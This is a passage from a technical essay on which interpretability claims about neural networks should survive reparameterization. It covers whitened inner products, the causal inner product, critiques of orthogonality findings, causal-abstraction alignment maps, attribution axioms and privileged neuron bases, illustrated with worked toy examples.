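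It also discards the relative scales of directions, which Kornblith and colleagues wanted comparisons to respect. Directions in which the hidden vectors barely vary, perhaps only because of noise, then count as much as those in which they vary most. Researchers often limit this by adding a small multiple of the identity to S before inverting it, but then the proof no longer holds. In the toy example, adding 0.1 times the identity gives a cosine of 0 before the rewriting and 0.15 after it.

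### When every angle is a right angle

The invariant 0 in the toy example might seem to show that the network keeps its two inputs apart. It would have been 0 for any two independent vectors. Take d independent points in d dimensions and make them the columns of a matrix H. Then S = HHᵀ/d, and the table of all whitened products is

HᵀS⁻¹H = d·Hᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹H = d·I.

After whitening, the inner product between any two different points is zero. Even the nearly parallel vectors (1,0) and (1,0.1), whose cosine is 0.995 before whitening, end up at right angles.

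Kornblith and colleagues raised this practical problem with scores invariant under all of GL(d). For any two sets of d linearly independent vectors, some invertible matrix maps one set to the other, so an invariant computed from the vectors alone must have the same value on both.

With more points than dimensions, whitened angles do carry information. If the toy network has a third input with hidden vector (1,1), S⁻¹ becomes [[2,−1],[−1,2]] and the cosine between the first two vectors becomes −0.5. If the third vector is (2,0) instead, the cosine is 0. The angle now depends on how the third vector combines the first two, and no invertible matrix can change that combination.

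Even then, simple counting fixes the typical size of the cosines. For n points, the matrix HᵀS⁻¹H/n is a projection onto a d-dimensional space, so the squares of its entries always sum to d. If the whitened vectors all have the same length, the root-mean-square cosine between different points must be

√((n − d)/(d(n − 1))).

After whitening, the typical size of the cosine between two points is 0.5 for the three points (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). For 32,000 points in 4,096 dimensions it is about 0.015, whatever the points are. So when a researcher reports that whitened vectors are nearly orthogonal on average, the number of points and dimensions alone may explain the result. Only the pattern of which pairs have larger or smaller cosines can be informative.

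### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch whiten a language model's unembedding vectors, which the readout uses to score tokens. They call two concepts causally separable if the concepts can vary independently. English versus French and male versus female are separable because all four combinations exist: "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". English versus French and English versus Russian are not separable, because no word can be French and Russian at once. A causal inner product is any inner product under which separable concepts are at right angles.

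To find one, they assume that if a word is drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, its value on one concept gives no information about its value on a separable concept. For example, learning that the word is French should not make it more likely to refer to a woman. The assumption applies only to the vocabulary, since French passages in ordinary text might well mention men more often. The proof needs only the weaker condition that the two concepts are uncorrelated over the vocabulary.

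Let γ_W be the direction in which token vectors differ on concept W, for example "queen" minus "king", and let M be the matrix of the inner product. Park, Choe and Veitch prove that adding Mγ_W to a hidden vector changes only W. For separable concepts W and Z, orthogonality requires γ_WᵀMγ_Z = 0, and the lack of correlation requires γ_WᵀM·C·Mγ_Z = 0, where C is the covariance of the token vectors. Choosing the inverse covariance, M = C⁻¹, makes these two conditions identical.

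The product γ_WᵀC⁻¹γ_Z is invariant for the same reason as before. A rewriting multiplies all token vectors by a matrix A and may add one shared vector. The shared vector does not affect the covariance C, which becomes ACAᵀ. The rule also converts readouts into displacements. The impossibility result of Yao and colleagues does not apply to this rule because it uses C as well as the readout, and C changes along with the readout.

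A model with a final RMSNorm doesn't need whitening for invariance, though, because once the norm's gains are folded into the readout, the permitted reparameterizations preserve ordinary cosines between differences of token vectors. Any argument for using the causal inner product in such a model therefore has to rely on the assumption about concepts.

Park, Choe and Veitch tested the product on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B. Most pairs were nearly orthogonal, and the exceptions formed blocks of related concepts, such as the verb forms and the language pairs. Capitalization overlapped with the language pairs except French versus Spanish, perhaps because those two languages capitalize in similar ways. Park, Choe and Veitch also used the rule to steer the model by adding the male-to-female displacement to the final hidden vector for "Long live the". This made "queen" the most likely next word, and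 at larger strengths "king" dropped out of the top five. The displacement did not change the odds of "King" against "king".

This last result is less independent of the orthogonality than it looks. Adding αC⁻¹γ_W to the final hidden vector changes the score of "King" minus the score of "king" by α times the causal inner product of γ_W with the difference between the two words' vectors. If that product is near zero, the odds of "King" relative to "king" must stay nearly the same. The steering test does show that the product measures how much moving along one concept affects the scores for another.

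### The objection that everything comes out orthogonal

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) argues that the near-orthogonality is mostly a product of whitening and high dimension. Its main target is a sequel, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025), which uses the same whitened space for concepts without natural opposites, such as "animal". Park, Choe and colleagues derive a right angle between a parent concept and the step from the parent to one of its children, such as between "animal" and "mammal" minus "animal". They also find that sibling categories form the corners of a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle.

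Golechha and colleagues ran the published code and got similar right angles and simplices from five nonsense categories of unrelated words, and again from a random, untrained table of token vectors. In n dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is 0.022 for the model used, Gemma-2B, with its 2,048 dimensions. A finding of near-orthogonality would have to beat that baseline. They also object that joy and sadness come out orthogonal, although opposites should point in opposite directions.

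One of their examples shows how little the parent-child relation can mean. Take six tokens, a to f, in six dimensions. Whitening can make their vectors orthogonal, with length 1. Declare that a, b and c are "bleggs" and that a alone is a "lant", and represent each category by the average of its tokens. Then "blegg" is (a + b + c)/3. Its dot product with "lant" is 1/3, and so is its dot product with itself, so "blegg" is exactly orthogonal to "lant" minus "blegg". The categories are invented, and the relation holds anyway. (Golechha and colleagues write sums instead of averages, for which this particular relation fails, but their point survives the correction.)

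One of the criticized authors replied in the comments on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a shorter version of the critique. The author conceded that the original experiments lacked baselines but disputed the result for emotions. The plot had never included an estimated vector for joy. With one, the cosine between joy and sadness was 0.22, about ten times the random baseline. That cosine is positive, whereas the critics expected joy and sadness to be opposed.

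The reply then describes new controls. If a child concept gets a random parent, the right angle disappears, because a parent p is orthogonal to c − p only if c·p equals p·p, and a random parent has c·p near zero. High dimension alone therefore can't explain the relation. However, shuffling the token vectors among the tokens preserved the right angle, because the parent's word list still contained the child's, as in the blegg example. In the last control, which estimated parent and child from separate words, only the unshuffled vectors kept the right angle.

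That control is a good answer for hierarchies, but it doesn't support the broader claim that near-orthogonality between separable concepts shows something the model learned. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) gives a further reason to doubt that claim. With enough dimensions, concept vectors in its simulations of a simplified language model tended to become nearly orthogonal whether or not the concepts depended on each other.

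Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, accept that whitening can produce near-orthogonality and study the exceptions instead. This is the right choice, because counting fixes the average size of the cosines. They computed 28 contrasts between pairs of eight European languages in three models. Most contrasts with no language in common were nearly orthogonal, and the exceptions followed known relationships between languages. But related languages also share spellings, so some of the overlap could come from words that use the same token in both languages. Shuffled controls like those for the hierarchies would help to separate the effect of shared tokens from that of language relationships.

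Yao and colleagues describe only part of the dispute when they call it a question about which inner product supports the claim of orthogonality. Golechha and colleagues could accept the causal inner product and still object that orthogonality under it is too easy to obtain.

### The interaction basis

Lucius Bushnaq, a co-author of that critique, had already proposed a different way to compute coordinates in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024). The aim is to remove every part of a network's description that doesn't affect its outputs. Whether a part affects them can depend on the data as well as the architecture. If a layer's hidden vectors all lie in a plane within a three-dimensional space, the next layer's weights for the direction perpendicular to the plane can take any value without changing an output on that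 data. Weights can also vary freely when the gradients passed back to a layer span fewer dimensions than the layer has. The method doesn't remove a third source of freedom, which arises when ReLU neurons are active on exactly the same inputs.

The interaction basis is derived from the matrix of second derivatives of a loss that compares the network's outputs with its own original outputs. Changing the weights in a direction where this loss is flat doesn't change the outputs. If activations are roughly independent of gradients, and different layers are roughly independent of each other, the matrix splits into two smaller matrices at each layer. One is the average of hhᵀ over the data, where h is the layer's activation vector, and the other is the corresponding average for gradients. Combining these two matrices gives the basis.

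The toy network shows why such a combination can fix the axes as well as the angles. When h becomes Dh, a gradient g becomes D⁻ᵀg, as a readout does. So if K is the average of ggᵀ, the product SK becomes DSKD⁻¹. Its eigenvalues stay the same, and its eigenvectors are multiplied by D. In the original network, the gradient is the readout (2,3) on both inputs, and SK has eigenvalues 6.5 and 0, with eigenvectors (2,3) and (3,−2). After the rewriting, the eigenvalues are the same and the eigenvectors are D(2,3) = (5,3) and D(3,−2) = (1,−2).

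These numbers can also be interpreted in terms of the outputs, which are 2 and 3 and have an average square of 6.5. Moving a hidden vector along (3,−2) never changes the output, so we can drop that direction. Whitening by the hidden vectors alone would have given both directions equal weight.

If no two eigenvalues are equal, the axes are determined up to sign and length. A claim about one coordinate can then be invariant under GL(d), which was not possible with whitening. Bushnaq and colleagues proved that if the layers are linear, the interactions between them become diagonal, so each coordinate affects only one coordinate of the next layer. They conjectured that the basis would also make real networks easier to interpret.

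Apollo Research's *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) reports tests of a later version. In a network trained for modular addition and in an image classifier, this version gave sparser interactions between layers than principal component analysis did. In language models it did not substantially improve sparsity or interpretability. One possible reason is that a basis with at most d directions cannot give separate axes to more than d features. The basis was as invariant in the language models as in the small networks, but its invariance didn't make it useful there.

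### The dispute about sharp minima

Researchers had a similar argument earlier about the weights. Many believed that networks generalize better when training ends in a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. They measured flatness with the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. In 2017 Dinh and colleagues pointed out that rescaling the weights can make the same function look sharp or flat.

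The loss ½(ab − 6)² is at its minimum whenever ab = 6, and its largest curvature there is a² + b². This is 13 at (a, b) = (2, 3), 37 at (1, 6) and about 3,600 at (0.1, 60), although all three pairs give the same product. So without some further restriction, curvature can't explain why a function generalizes.

Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, trace the problem to the metric, an inner product on the space of weights. Researchers usually take it to be the identity, drop it from the formulas, and then forget to transform it. For a single weight θ with loss ½cθ², the curvature is c. If we write ψ = 2θ, the loss is cψ²/8 and the curvature falls to c/4. But a unit step in ψ is half a unit step in θ, so the metric also falls, from 1 to 1/4, and curvature divided by metric is still c. In general, if G is the metric and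 H the Hessian, the determinant, trace and eigenvalues of G⁻¹H at a minimum don't change under reparameterization, for any starting metric.

Kristiadi and colleagues study only changes of variable, which rename the same weights, and leave symmetries that move between different weights to future work. For those symmetries, transforming the metric gives an answer that depends on the starting point. If we start with the identity metric at (2,3) and carry it to (1,6), the trace of G⁻¹H is 13 at both points, but if we start with the identity at (1,6) and carry it to (2,3), the trace is 37 at both.

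Researchers who want one answer need a rule that computes the metric from the network's weights. One such rule measures each change in a weight relative to that weight's size, so G has entries 1/a² and 1/b². The trace is then 2a²b² = 72 for every pair with ab = 6. Another rule first moves to the balanced pair, where a and b are equal in size, and measures the ordinary curvature there, which gives a different invariant value, 12.

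### Several rules, several answers

Hidden vectors have the same problem. Suppose the toy network gets another output, with readout (1,0), so that its outputs are (2,1) on the first input and (3,0) on the second. We could define the similarity of two hidden vectors as the cosine between the outputs they produce. Apart from subtracting a mean, the causal inner product compares hidden vectors in the same way, using the covariance of the token vectors rather than its inverse. A rewriting doesn't change any output, so this cosine is invariant too.

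| How to measure the angle between the first two hidden vectors | Cosine before D | Cosine after D |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dot product | 0 | 0.71 |
| Whitening by those two hidden vectors | 0 | 0 |
| Whitening after adding a third input at (1,1) | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Scores for the two outputs | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Requiring invariance rules out the top row but not the other three, in which the vectors are unrelated, partly opposed and nearly parallel. The two middle rows use the same formula on different data. In a language model, whitening on computer code could likewise give a different result from whitening on novels. Another invariant rule would be a metric based on how much displacing a hidden vector changes the output probabilities.

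Requiring separable concepts to be orthogonal also doesn't determine a unique inner product. An inner product in d dimensions has d(d + 1)/2 free numbers, and Park, Choe and Veitch count only d(d − 1)/2 constraints, leaving d free. They set these to 1 and say they have no principle for doing so. The choice affects other angles. If two separable concepts lie along the coordinate axes, multiplying the squared length of the second axis by 9 keeps them at right angles but lowers the cosine between (1,1) and the first axis from 0.71 to 0.32.

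Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, leave the choice of coordinates open. They assume that each concept is a unit vector in some canonical space. To map hidden vectors into that space, they try both the identity map, which leaves the vectors unchanged, and a map based on the covariance of the token vectors. To build a steering vector, they take the difference between the hidden vectors for each pair of prompts, divide it by its length in the canonical space, and add up the results. Under the covariance map, this length measures how unevenly the difference changes the scores across the vocabulary, so a pair that barely affects the scores gets more weight than it would under the identity map.

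Cosines between scores compare two hidden vectors by their effects on the output, while whitening by hidden vectors compares them relative to the variation in a dataset. To choose a rule, a researcher has to state which comparison the claim is about, then check that the resulting angle predicts something the angles from other rules don't.

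## How many rewritings a claim should have to survive

A claim that survives more rewritings usually gives less information about each network, so purists and pragmatists disagree first about how many rewritings to require. Joshi and colleagues call a quantity identifiable up to an equivalence class if it is constant within each class and varies between classes. Invariance guarantees only the first condition. The number 7, for example, is invariant under every rewriting of every network, but it doesn't distinguish one network from another.

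### Every smooth change of coordinates

The most demanding proposal, from alignment researcher John Wentworth, is that interpretability tools should give the same answer after any smooth, reversible change of coordinates at any layer, even a conversion to polar coordinates. In a network where layer i computes x_{i+1} = f_i(x_i), he asks what structure survives every such change to the states x_i.

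A bottleneck survives any change of coordinates. Suppose the states x_i and x_{i+1} each have 512 entries, but 22 numbers computed from x_i are enough to determine x_{i+1}. Then 22 numbers are still enough after a change of coordinates for either state. Researchers can look for bottlenecks by checking the rank of the layer's Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives of each output entry with respect to each input entry) at many points.

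To first order at a single point, the rank of a layer's Jacobian J is the only property that every change of coordinates preserves. By the chain rule, new input coordinates with Jacobian A and new output coordinates with Jacobian B turn J into BJA⁻¹. We can choose any invertible A and B to simplify J. Suppose a layer sends (a, b) to (a + 2b, 2a + 4b). If we use s = a + 2b and t = b as input coordinates and replace the output (p, q) with (p, q − 2p), the layer sends (s, t) to (s, 0). Row and column operations of this kind turn any matrix of rank r into one with r ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so a change of coordinates can turn any Jacobian into any other of the same size and rank.

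Slightly more information survives changes of coordinates in a chain of layers than in a single layer, because adjacent layers must use the same coordinates for the space between them. Suppose one layer keeps only the first of two entries. If the next layer also keeps only the first, their product has rank 1, but if it keeps only the second, the product has rank 0. Each layer by itself has rank 1 in both cases.

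A function's global topology also survives a change of coordinates. Wentworth starts from a discrete analogue, functions that map the set {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} to itself, where a change of coordinates is a relabelling. If a function sends three inputs to one value and two to another, no relabelling turns it into a function that sends four inputs to one value and one to another. Counting inputs doesn't work for continuous states, since a smooth map can stretch an interval over a whole line, but the topology of the set of inputs that share an output is still invariant. For example, a² + b² equals 1 on a circle, and b equals 1 on a line. Both functions have rank 1 there, but no smooth reversible map turns a circle into a line.

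Researchers often hope to find that a layer is sparse, meaning that each output depends on only a few inputs, but this property need not survive a change of coordinates. In the example above, both outputs depended on both inputs until we changed coordinates. Then one output depended on a single input and the other on none. If we can always find coordinates that make a layer sparse, we learn nothing about the network by finding them. Wentworth thinks sparsity should play a big role in a working theory. He guesses that bottlenecks would give us a bit less than half of interpretability, and that the rest of topology would add a small amount.

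Even Wentworth concludes that something has to restrict the freedom to change coordinates, and considers three candidates. One is the structure of the data. For example, neighbouring pixels in an image are related, and an arbitrary change of coordinates would lose that relationship. But relying on this structure brings in what researchers already know about images, when they wanted to find only what the network had learned.

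Another is the random initialization. The coordinates that make every layer sparse may be so sensitive to the weights that a tiny change in them, with hardly any effect on the network's behaviour, would require quite different coordinates. Wentworth found it most promising to allow only coordinate changes that are not this sensitive.

The last candidate is training by gradient descent. Wentworth suggests studying the whole training process in a coordinate-free way, and guesses this would mostly lead back to the sensitivity condition. The experiments with Adam suggest that training matters more than this guess implies, since running Adam in rotated coordinates was enough to remove the outliers from a model's residual stream.

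### Comparing two networks

A similarity score that is invariant under every invertible linear map can fail to distinguish two networks. Let the rows of an n × p matrix X be one network's hidden vectors for n inputs, with p neurons, and let Y be the same for another network. Let s(X, Z) score how similar X is to another representation Z, and suppose that replacing X with XA leaves the score unchanged for every invertible A. Kornblith and colleagues prove that if X and Y both have rank n, then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z).

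Rank n requires at least as many neurons as inputs. If the numbers are equal, some invertible matrix maps X to Y, as in the discussion of whitening. If there are more neurons, we can add p − n rows to X to make an invertible square matrix X′, do the same to Y to make Y′, and let A = X′⁻¹Y′. Then X′A = Y′, and the top n rows of this equation give XA = Y. With 4,000 sentences and a layer of 4,096 dimensions, the score would be the same for a trained model and a randomly initialized one, whatever they are both compared with, provided each model's sentence vectors are linearly independent.

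Kornblith and colleagues' score, centered kernel alignment, is unchanged by fewer transformations. It could match the layers of networks trained from different initializations, which earlier scores failed to do.

More data also solves the problem for linear maps, as it does for whitened angles. It doesn't for Wentworth's larger set of maps, because in two or more dimensions a smooth reversible map can send any finite set of distinct points to any other set of the same size. If all of these maps are allowed, the hidden vectors for a finite dataset show only which inputs share a vector.

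### Matching a network to an algorithm

Researchers often use causal abstraction to test a claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm. They pair each intermediate variable of the algorithm with part of the network's hidden state, then replace that part with the value it takes on a different input. The test succeeds if the network's answer changes as the algorithm's would. The share of successes is called the interchange intervention accuracy. Single neurons rarely correspond to an algorithm's variables, so researchers first apply a reversible change of coordinates, called an alignment map. They make the replacement in the new coordinates and then map back.

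The claim is then that the algorithm's variables are present in some allowed coordinates. If the allowed maps form a group, the claim survives every rewriting in the group, because the alignment map can undo the rewriting. But a larger group also makes the claim easier to satisfy.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the alignment map, any algorithm matches any network under five assumptions:

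1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. No two inputs give the same hidden state at any layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some hidden vector that leads to it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The alignment map in the proof works like a lookup table. Since every input has its own hidden state, the map can put the algorithm's variable in one coordinate and everything else about the input in the others. When an intervention changes the variable, the map sends the new combination to a hidden vector that happens to produce the algorithm's answer. The third assumption guarantees that such a vector exists. The theorem doesn't require the map to be smooth, so it allows more freedom than Wentworth does.

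A map can exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained nonlinear maps. Their experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that can't do the task. One task was to decide whether two pairs of objects either both match or both differ. On a small, randomly initialized network, the most complex map reached an intervention accuracy of over 80%.

A second task used short stories in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to name the recipient, Juana. Nonlinear maps almost perfectly matched an algorithm for this task to randomly initialized Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Rotations came close to a perfect match on the largest model only once it was fully trained, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards linear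 maps, but that they can't justify the preference formally.

The nonlinear maps failed when the test stories used names that were not in the training stories. This suggests that the maps had memorized a good deal about particular names, and that testing on new kinds of input would expose many false matches. Such testing probably wouldn't expose all of them, since the maps worked on unseen examples of the kind they were trained on.

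Allowing only linear maps is not a complete safeguard either. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear alignment maps connect causally unrelated features and so imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject came to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Pure rotations, by contrast, missed meaningful representations in tasks that needed a more flexible map.

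### Function, computation and weights

How much invariance to demand of a claim depends on what the claim is about. Suppose two programs sort lists of numbers from 1 to 9. The swapping program compares neighbouring entries and exchanges any that are out of order, until no exchange is needed. The counting program counts how often each number occurs in a single pass through the list, then writes out that many of each in increasing order. Both turn (3,1,2) into (1,2,3), and they produce the same output for every other list.

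"It returns the numbers in ascending order" is a claim about the function, so it must be true of both programs or of neither. "It compares neighbouring entries" is a claim about the computation, and is true only of the swapping program. "It has a variable called *total*" is a claim about the stored text, since renaming the variable makes it false without affecting the computation. In a neural network, the stored weights correspond to the program's text.

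The two programs respond differently to changes. If someone raises the count of 2s by one halfway through, the counting program returns (1,2,2,3), but the swapping program has no count to raise. If someone later adds the number 12 to the lists, the swapping program still works, but the counting program needs a new counter. A claim that has to be true of both programs can't mention swaps or counts. Anyone who requires claims to survive every rewriting that preserves the function therefore rules out claims about how a network computes that function, which are the claims mechanistic interpretability is meant to make.

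Transformers can differ in the same way. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) describes six hand-written transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two count. From each, Sun and Toneva generated 100 variants with different weights and architectures but the same method, all at least 96% accurate. They then measured how well a linear map could turn one network's hidden vectors into another's. Their score is near 1 when this comparison can't separate two sets of variants and near 0 when it can. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

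A comparison that allows for linear changes of coordinates can thus still detect a difference in method. This is easier with handwritten networks, since trained ones may mix methods, but Sun and Toneva also found a difference in trained models. On the task of naming the recipient, the score averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, but 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. Earlier studies had found that the two families solve this task with different circuits.

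It is harder to say when two networks carry out the same computation. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) make the answer depend on which translations are allowed, and they show how much this choice matters with a small example. Two circuits each take two pairs of objects and decide whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. The comparing circuit computes B₁ (whether the first pair matches) and B₂ (whether the second pair matches), then checks whether B₁ equals B₂. The copying circuit computes B₁, computes the final answer D directly from all four objects, and copies D to the output.

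B₂ appears nowhere in the copying circuit, but it is true exactly when B₁ and D agree. Replacing (B₁, D) with (B₁, B₂) is therefore a reversible translation that turns the copying circuit into the comparing one. But to set B₁ to true in the copying circuit without disturbing B₂, we must fix B₁ and also rewire D to depend only on the second pair. Geiger and colleagues question whether a circuit that needs such complicated interventions implements the comparing algorithm.

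The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle similarly argued that if any mapping from physical states to program states will do, almost any physical object can count as running almost any program. A common response was that the mapping must respect causes and counterfactuals. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues shows that this requirement isn't enough for networks, because the theorem's alignment maps respect interventions, at least those that use values computed from actual inputs.

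But allowing no translation at all is too strict. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained on the task with two pairs. Researchers could match the comparing algorithm's variables to sets of neurons in that network only after they rotated a hidden layer.

Claims about the stored weights don't need to be invariant under reparameterization. Lee and Kondor rightly warn that working with one fixed checkpoint doesn't make its coordinates intrinsic to the information it represents, but many claims about a checkpoint, such as those an engineer relies on to quantize it, aren't about that information.

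### Dividing credit among the inputs

Full invariance is a reasonable demand for some claims. Feature attribution divides a network's output among its inputs, for example to show which pixels led a classifier to label an image "fireboat". In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) propose an axiom called implementation invariance, which requires identical attributions for any two networks that give equal outputs on all inputs. They reason that attribution means assigning credit or blame for the output to the input features, and that this definition doesn't refer to how the network is built.

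Two small networks show what the axiom excludes:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

If x₁ is greater than 1, f and g both subtract 1 from it. Otherwise both return 0, so they are equal everywhere. Both return 1 on the input (3,1) and 0 on the baseline (0,0).

The attribution method DeepLift compares each neuron's value on the input with its value on the baseline and passes credit backwards in proportion to the changes. In f, the final sum rises by 2, from −1 to 1, while the output rises by 1, so each unit of change in the sum receives half a unit of credit. That gives x₁ a credit of 1.5 and x₂ a credit of −0.5. In g, the final sum and the output both rise from 0 to 1, so each unit of change receives one unit of credit. The neuron fed by x₁ rises by 2, so x₁ gets a credit of 2, and x₂ gets −1.

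Sundararajan and colleagues propose integrated gradients instead. This method averages the gradient along the straight line from baseline to input, then multiplies each component of the average by the change in the corresponding input. Along this line the gradient is (0,0) for the first half and (1,−1) for the second. The credits are 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks, because gradients with respect to the inputs depend only on the function a network computes.

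Mechanistic descriptions of f and g should still differ, because the neuron that takes x₁ as input switches on at 0 in f and at 1 in g. This doesn't conflict with the axiom, since the credit given to inputs describes the function, while the switching point is part of how each network computes it.

Implementation invariance is optional even for attribution methods. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) notes that these methods could also depend on a model's implementation. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) defends the axiom by arguing that attributions might otherwise carry information about the architecture, but someone studying the mechanism might want that information. The axiom also can't apply unchanged to attributions to hidden neurons, because networks with the same outputs may not have corresponding neurons.

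The axiom also doesn't determine how to divide the credit between inputs. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with input (1,3) and baseline (0,0), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while the Shapley–Shubik method from economics gives half to each. Both methods satisfy the axiom, and Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one result over the other seems somewhat subjective.

### Only what the architecture allows

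A middle answer is that claims about the computation must survive the rewritings that the architecture allows at the reading point, but need not survive any others. Yao and colleagues treat this group of rewritings as a minimum, the architectural floor, while the middle answer makes it the maximum as well.

Many claims can remain true under every rewriting in this group. A claim can still be true of f and not of g, for example, because no reordering or rescaling of neurons turns one into the other. Researchers can also calculate the group, as Godfrey and colleagues did for several activation functions.

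The group also accounts for much of the difference between networks trained from different seeds. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one image classifier to the later layers of another, allowing only a reordering and rescaling of neurons in between. At most layers, accuracy fell by less than about 10%. An unrestricted linear connection did better, so the networks also differed in ways that the group doesn't account for.

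One objection is that anyone can enlarge the group by adding a redundant linear layer, since once one matrix is split into a product of two, any invertible matrix and its inverse can be inserted between them. The toy network has such a layer, because it only computes 2x₁ + 3x₂. If we stored (2,3) as a single layer, there would be no hidden vectors and no angle between them to disagree about.

Adding an identity matrix after a layer of GELU neurons does not weaken claims about those neurons. We can rewrite the copied activations freely, but we can still only reorder the neurons themselves. So a claim that specifies the neurons' own activations, rather than the copies, has to survive the same rewritings as before.

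Suppose we insert an identity matrix P as an extra layer between the residual stream and each normalizer of an RMSNorm model. Any invertible matrix A can then act on the stream, provided the embeddings and the blocks' output matrices absorb A and every P becomes A⁻¹. Cosines between stream vectors therefore no longer survive every rewriting, even though adding P doesn't change the function the model computes.

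*Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) relies on an enlargement like this. It multiplies the residual stream by a different positive number at each depth, which requires a scalar on the connection that carries the stream past each block. Standard transformers have no such scalar. The paper acknowledges that adding one changes the architecture, but argues that only the function needs to stay the same. By that standard, the finding that GPT-J's residual stream grows over successive layers doesn't describe the model. The finding does count as a description of the model under the standard architecture's own group of reparameterizations, because that group preserves ratios of norms.

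If we allow someone to insert a redundant linear layer, it is hard to see why we shouldn't also allow a reversible nonlinear network followed by its inverse, which brings back Wentworth's full freedom. The middle answer therefore has to allow only rewritings that keep the model's existing architecture.

A redundant layer affects training, so that restriction isn't arbitrary. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) works out how a gradient step's effect on a product BA depends on the factors when the product is held fixed. If b and a are single numbers with ba = 6, and the loss rises by 1 for each unit of the product, one step with a small learning rate η lowers the product by about 13η from (b, a) = (3, 2) and by about 37η from (6, 1). If the network stored 6 as a single number, the step would lower it by η. The three networks start out computing the same function but compute different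 ones after a single step.

Developers sometimes train one architecture and deploy another. In low-rank fine-tuning, for example, they train a product BA and usually merge it into a single matrix afterwards. The merged version seems the right one to use for a claim about what the deployed model computes.

We can also make many claims survive the enlargement by naming the component that makes the coordinates matter. In the residual stream, that component is the normalizer, because it divides by a length. After we insert P and rewrite the stream with A, the model divides a stream vector x by the length of A⁻¹x. This is the length of x under the inner product A⁻ᵀA⁻¹, and cosines under that inner product equal the original cosines. The claim that two vectors are at right angles under the normalizer's inner product therefore remains true after the rewriting. Unlike a whitened cosine, it also refers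 to a step the network carries out.

Norms can be handled similarly, by using the ratio between the length of what a block adds and the length of the vector it adds to. Multiplying the stream by a different number at each depth changes how much it grows from layer to layer, but doesn't change this ratio. If nobody can name a component that uses the coordinates in a claim, the claim is probably about the stored weights rather than the computation.

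## Claims about individual neurons

Researchers often study what a neuron responds to by collecting the inputs that activate it most and looking for what they have in common. Szegedy et al. did the same for random directions, which are randomly weighted sums of a layer's neurons, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). On handwritten digits and in AlexNet, an early image classifier, the top images for a random direction resembled one another as much as the top images for a neuron did. They concluded that meaning probably lies in a layer's whole space of activations rather than in its individual neurons.

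If so, there is little reason to study neuron 8079 of a language model instead of a random mixture of its neighbours. But this result concerns what neurons respond to. Whether a neuron is a well-defined thing to study depends instead on the layer's nonlinear activation function.

### Rotating the input to a ReLU

Suppose two ReLU neurons receive the inputs (−2,1) on one example and (−2,−1) on another. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the activations are (0,1) and (0,0). A readout with weights (2,3) returns 3 and 0.

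Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees sends (a, b) to ((a − b)/√2, (a + b)/√2), so the inputs become (−2.12, −0.71) and (−0.71, −2.12). All four numbers are negative, so the activations are (0, 0) on both examples. Since the activations are the same, no later layer can return 3 for one example and 0 for the other, whatever its weights.

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, ran a version of Godfrey and colleagues' retraining test in which they rotated the inputs to the activation functions in one layer after another. Retraining could not make up for the rotations. The error rose about as much as it did when they replaced the same layers with random, untrained ones.

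Permitted rewritings of a network preserve the neuron axes up to their order and, for ReLU, a positive scale for each neuron. Godfrey and colleagues prove a converse for ReLU, that if every permitted rewriting maps a finite set of directions to itself, those directions all lie along the axes. The set can't contain (1,1), for example, because rescaling the first neuron turns (1,1) into (2,1), (3,1) and so on, and a finite set can't contain all of these directions.

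The only reparameterizations that GELU allows are reorderings of a layer's neurons. These leave the sum of all the neurons unchanged, and the sum of neurons 5 and 8 is as well defined as either neuron alone. Invariance alone therefore doesn't make individual neurons special. They are special because the network applies GELU to each neuron and not to their sums.

A purist about invariance can accept a claim about a neuron if it doesn't depend on the neuron's index or on a scale that the architecture doesn't fix. The claim also specifies which component makes the coordinates matter.

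### Counting concepts before and after a rotation

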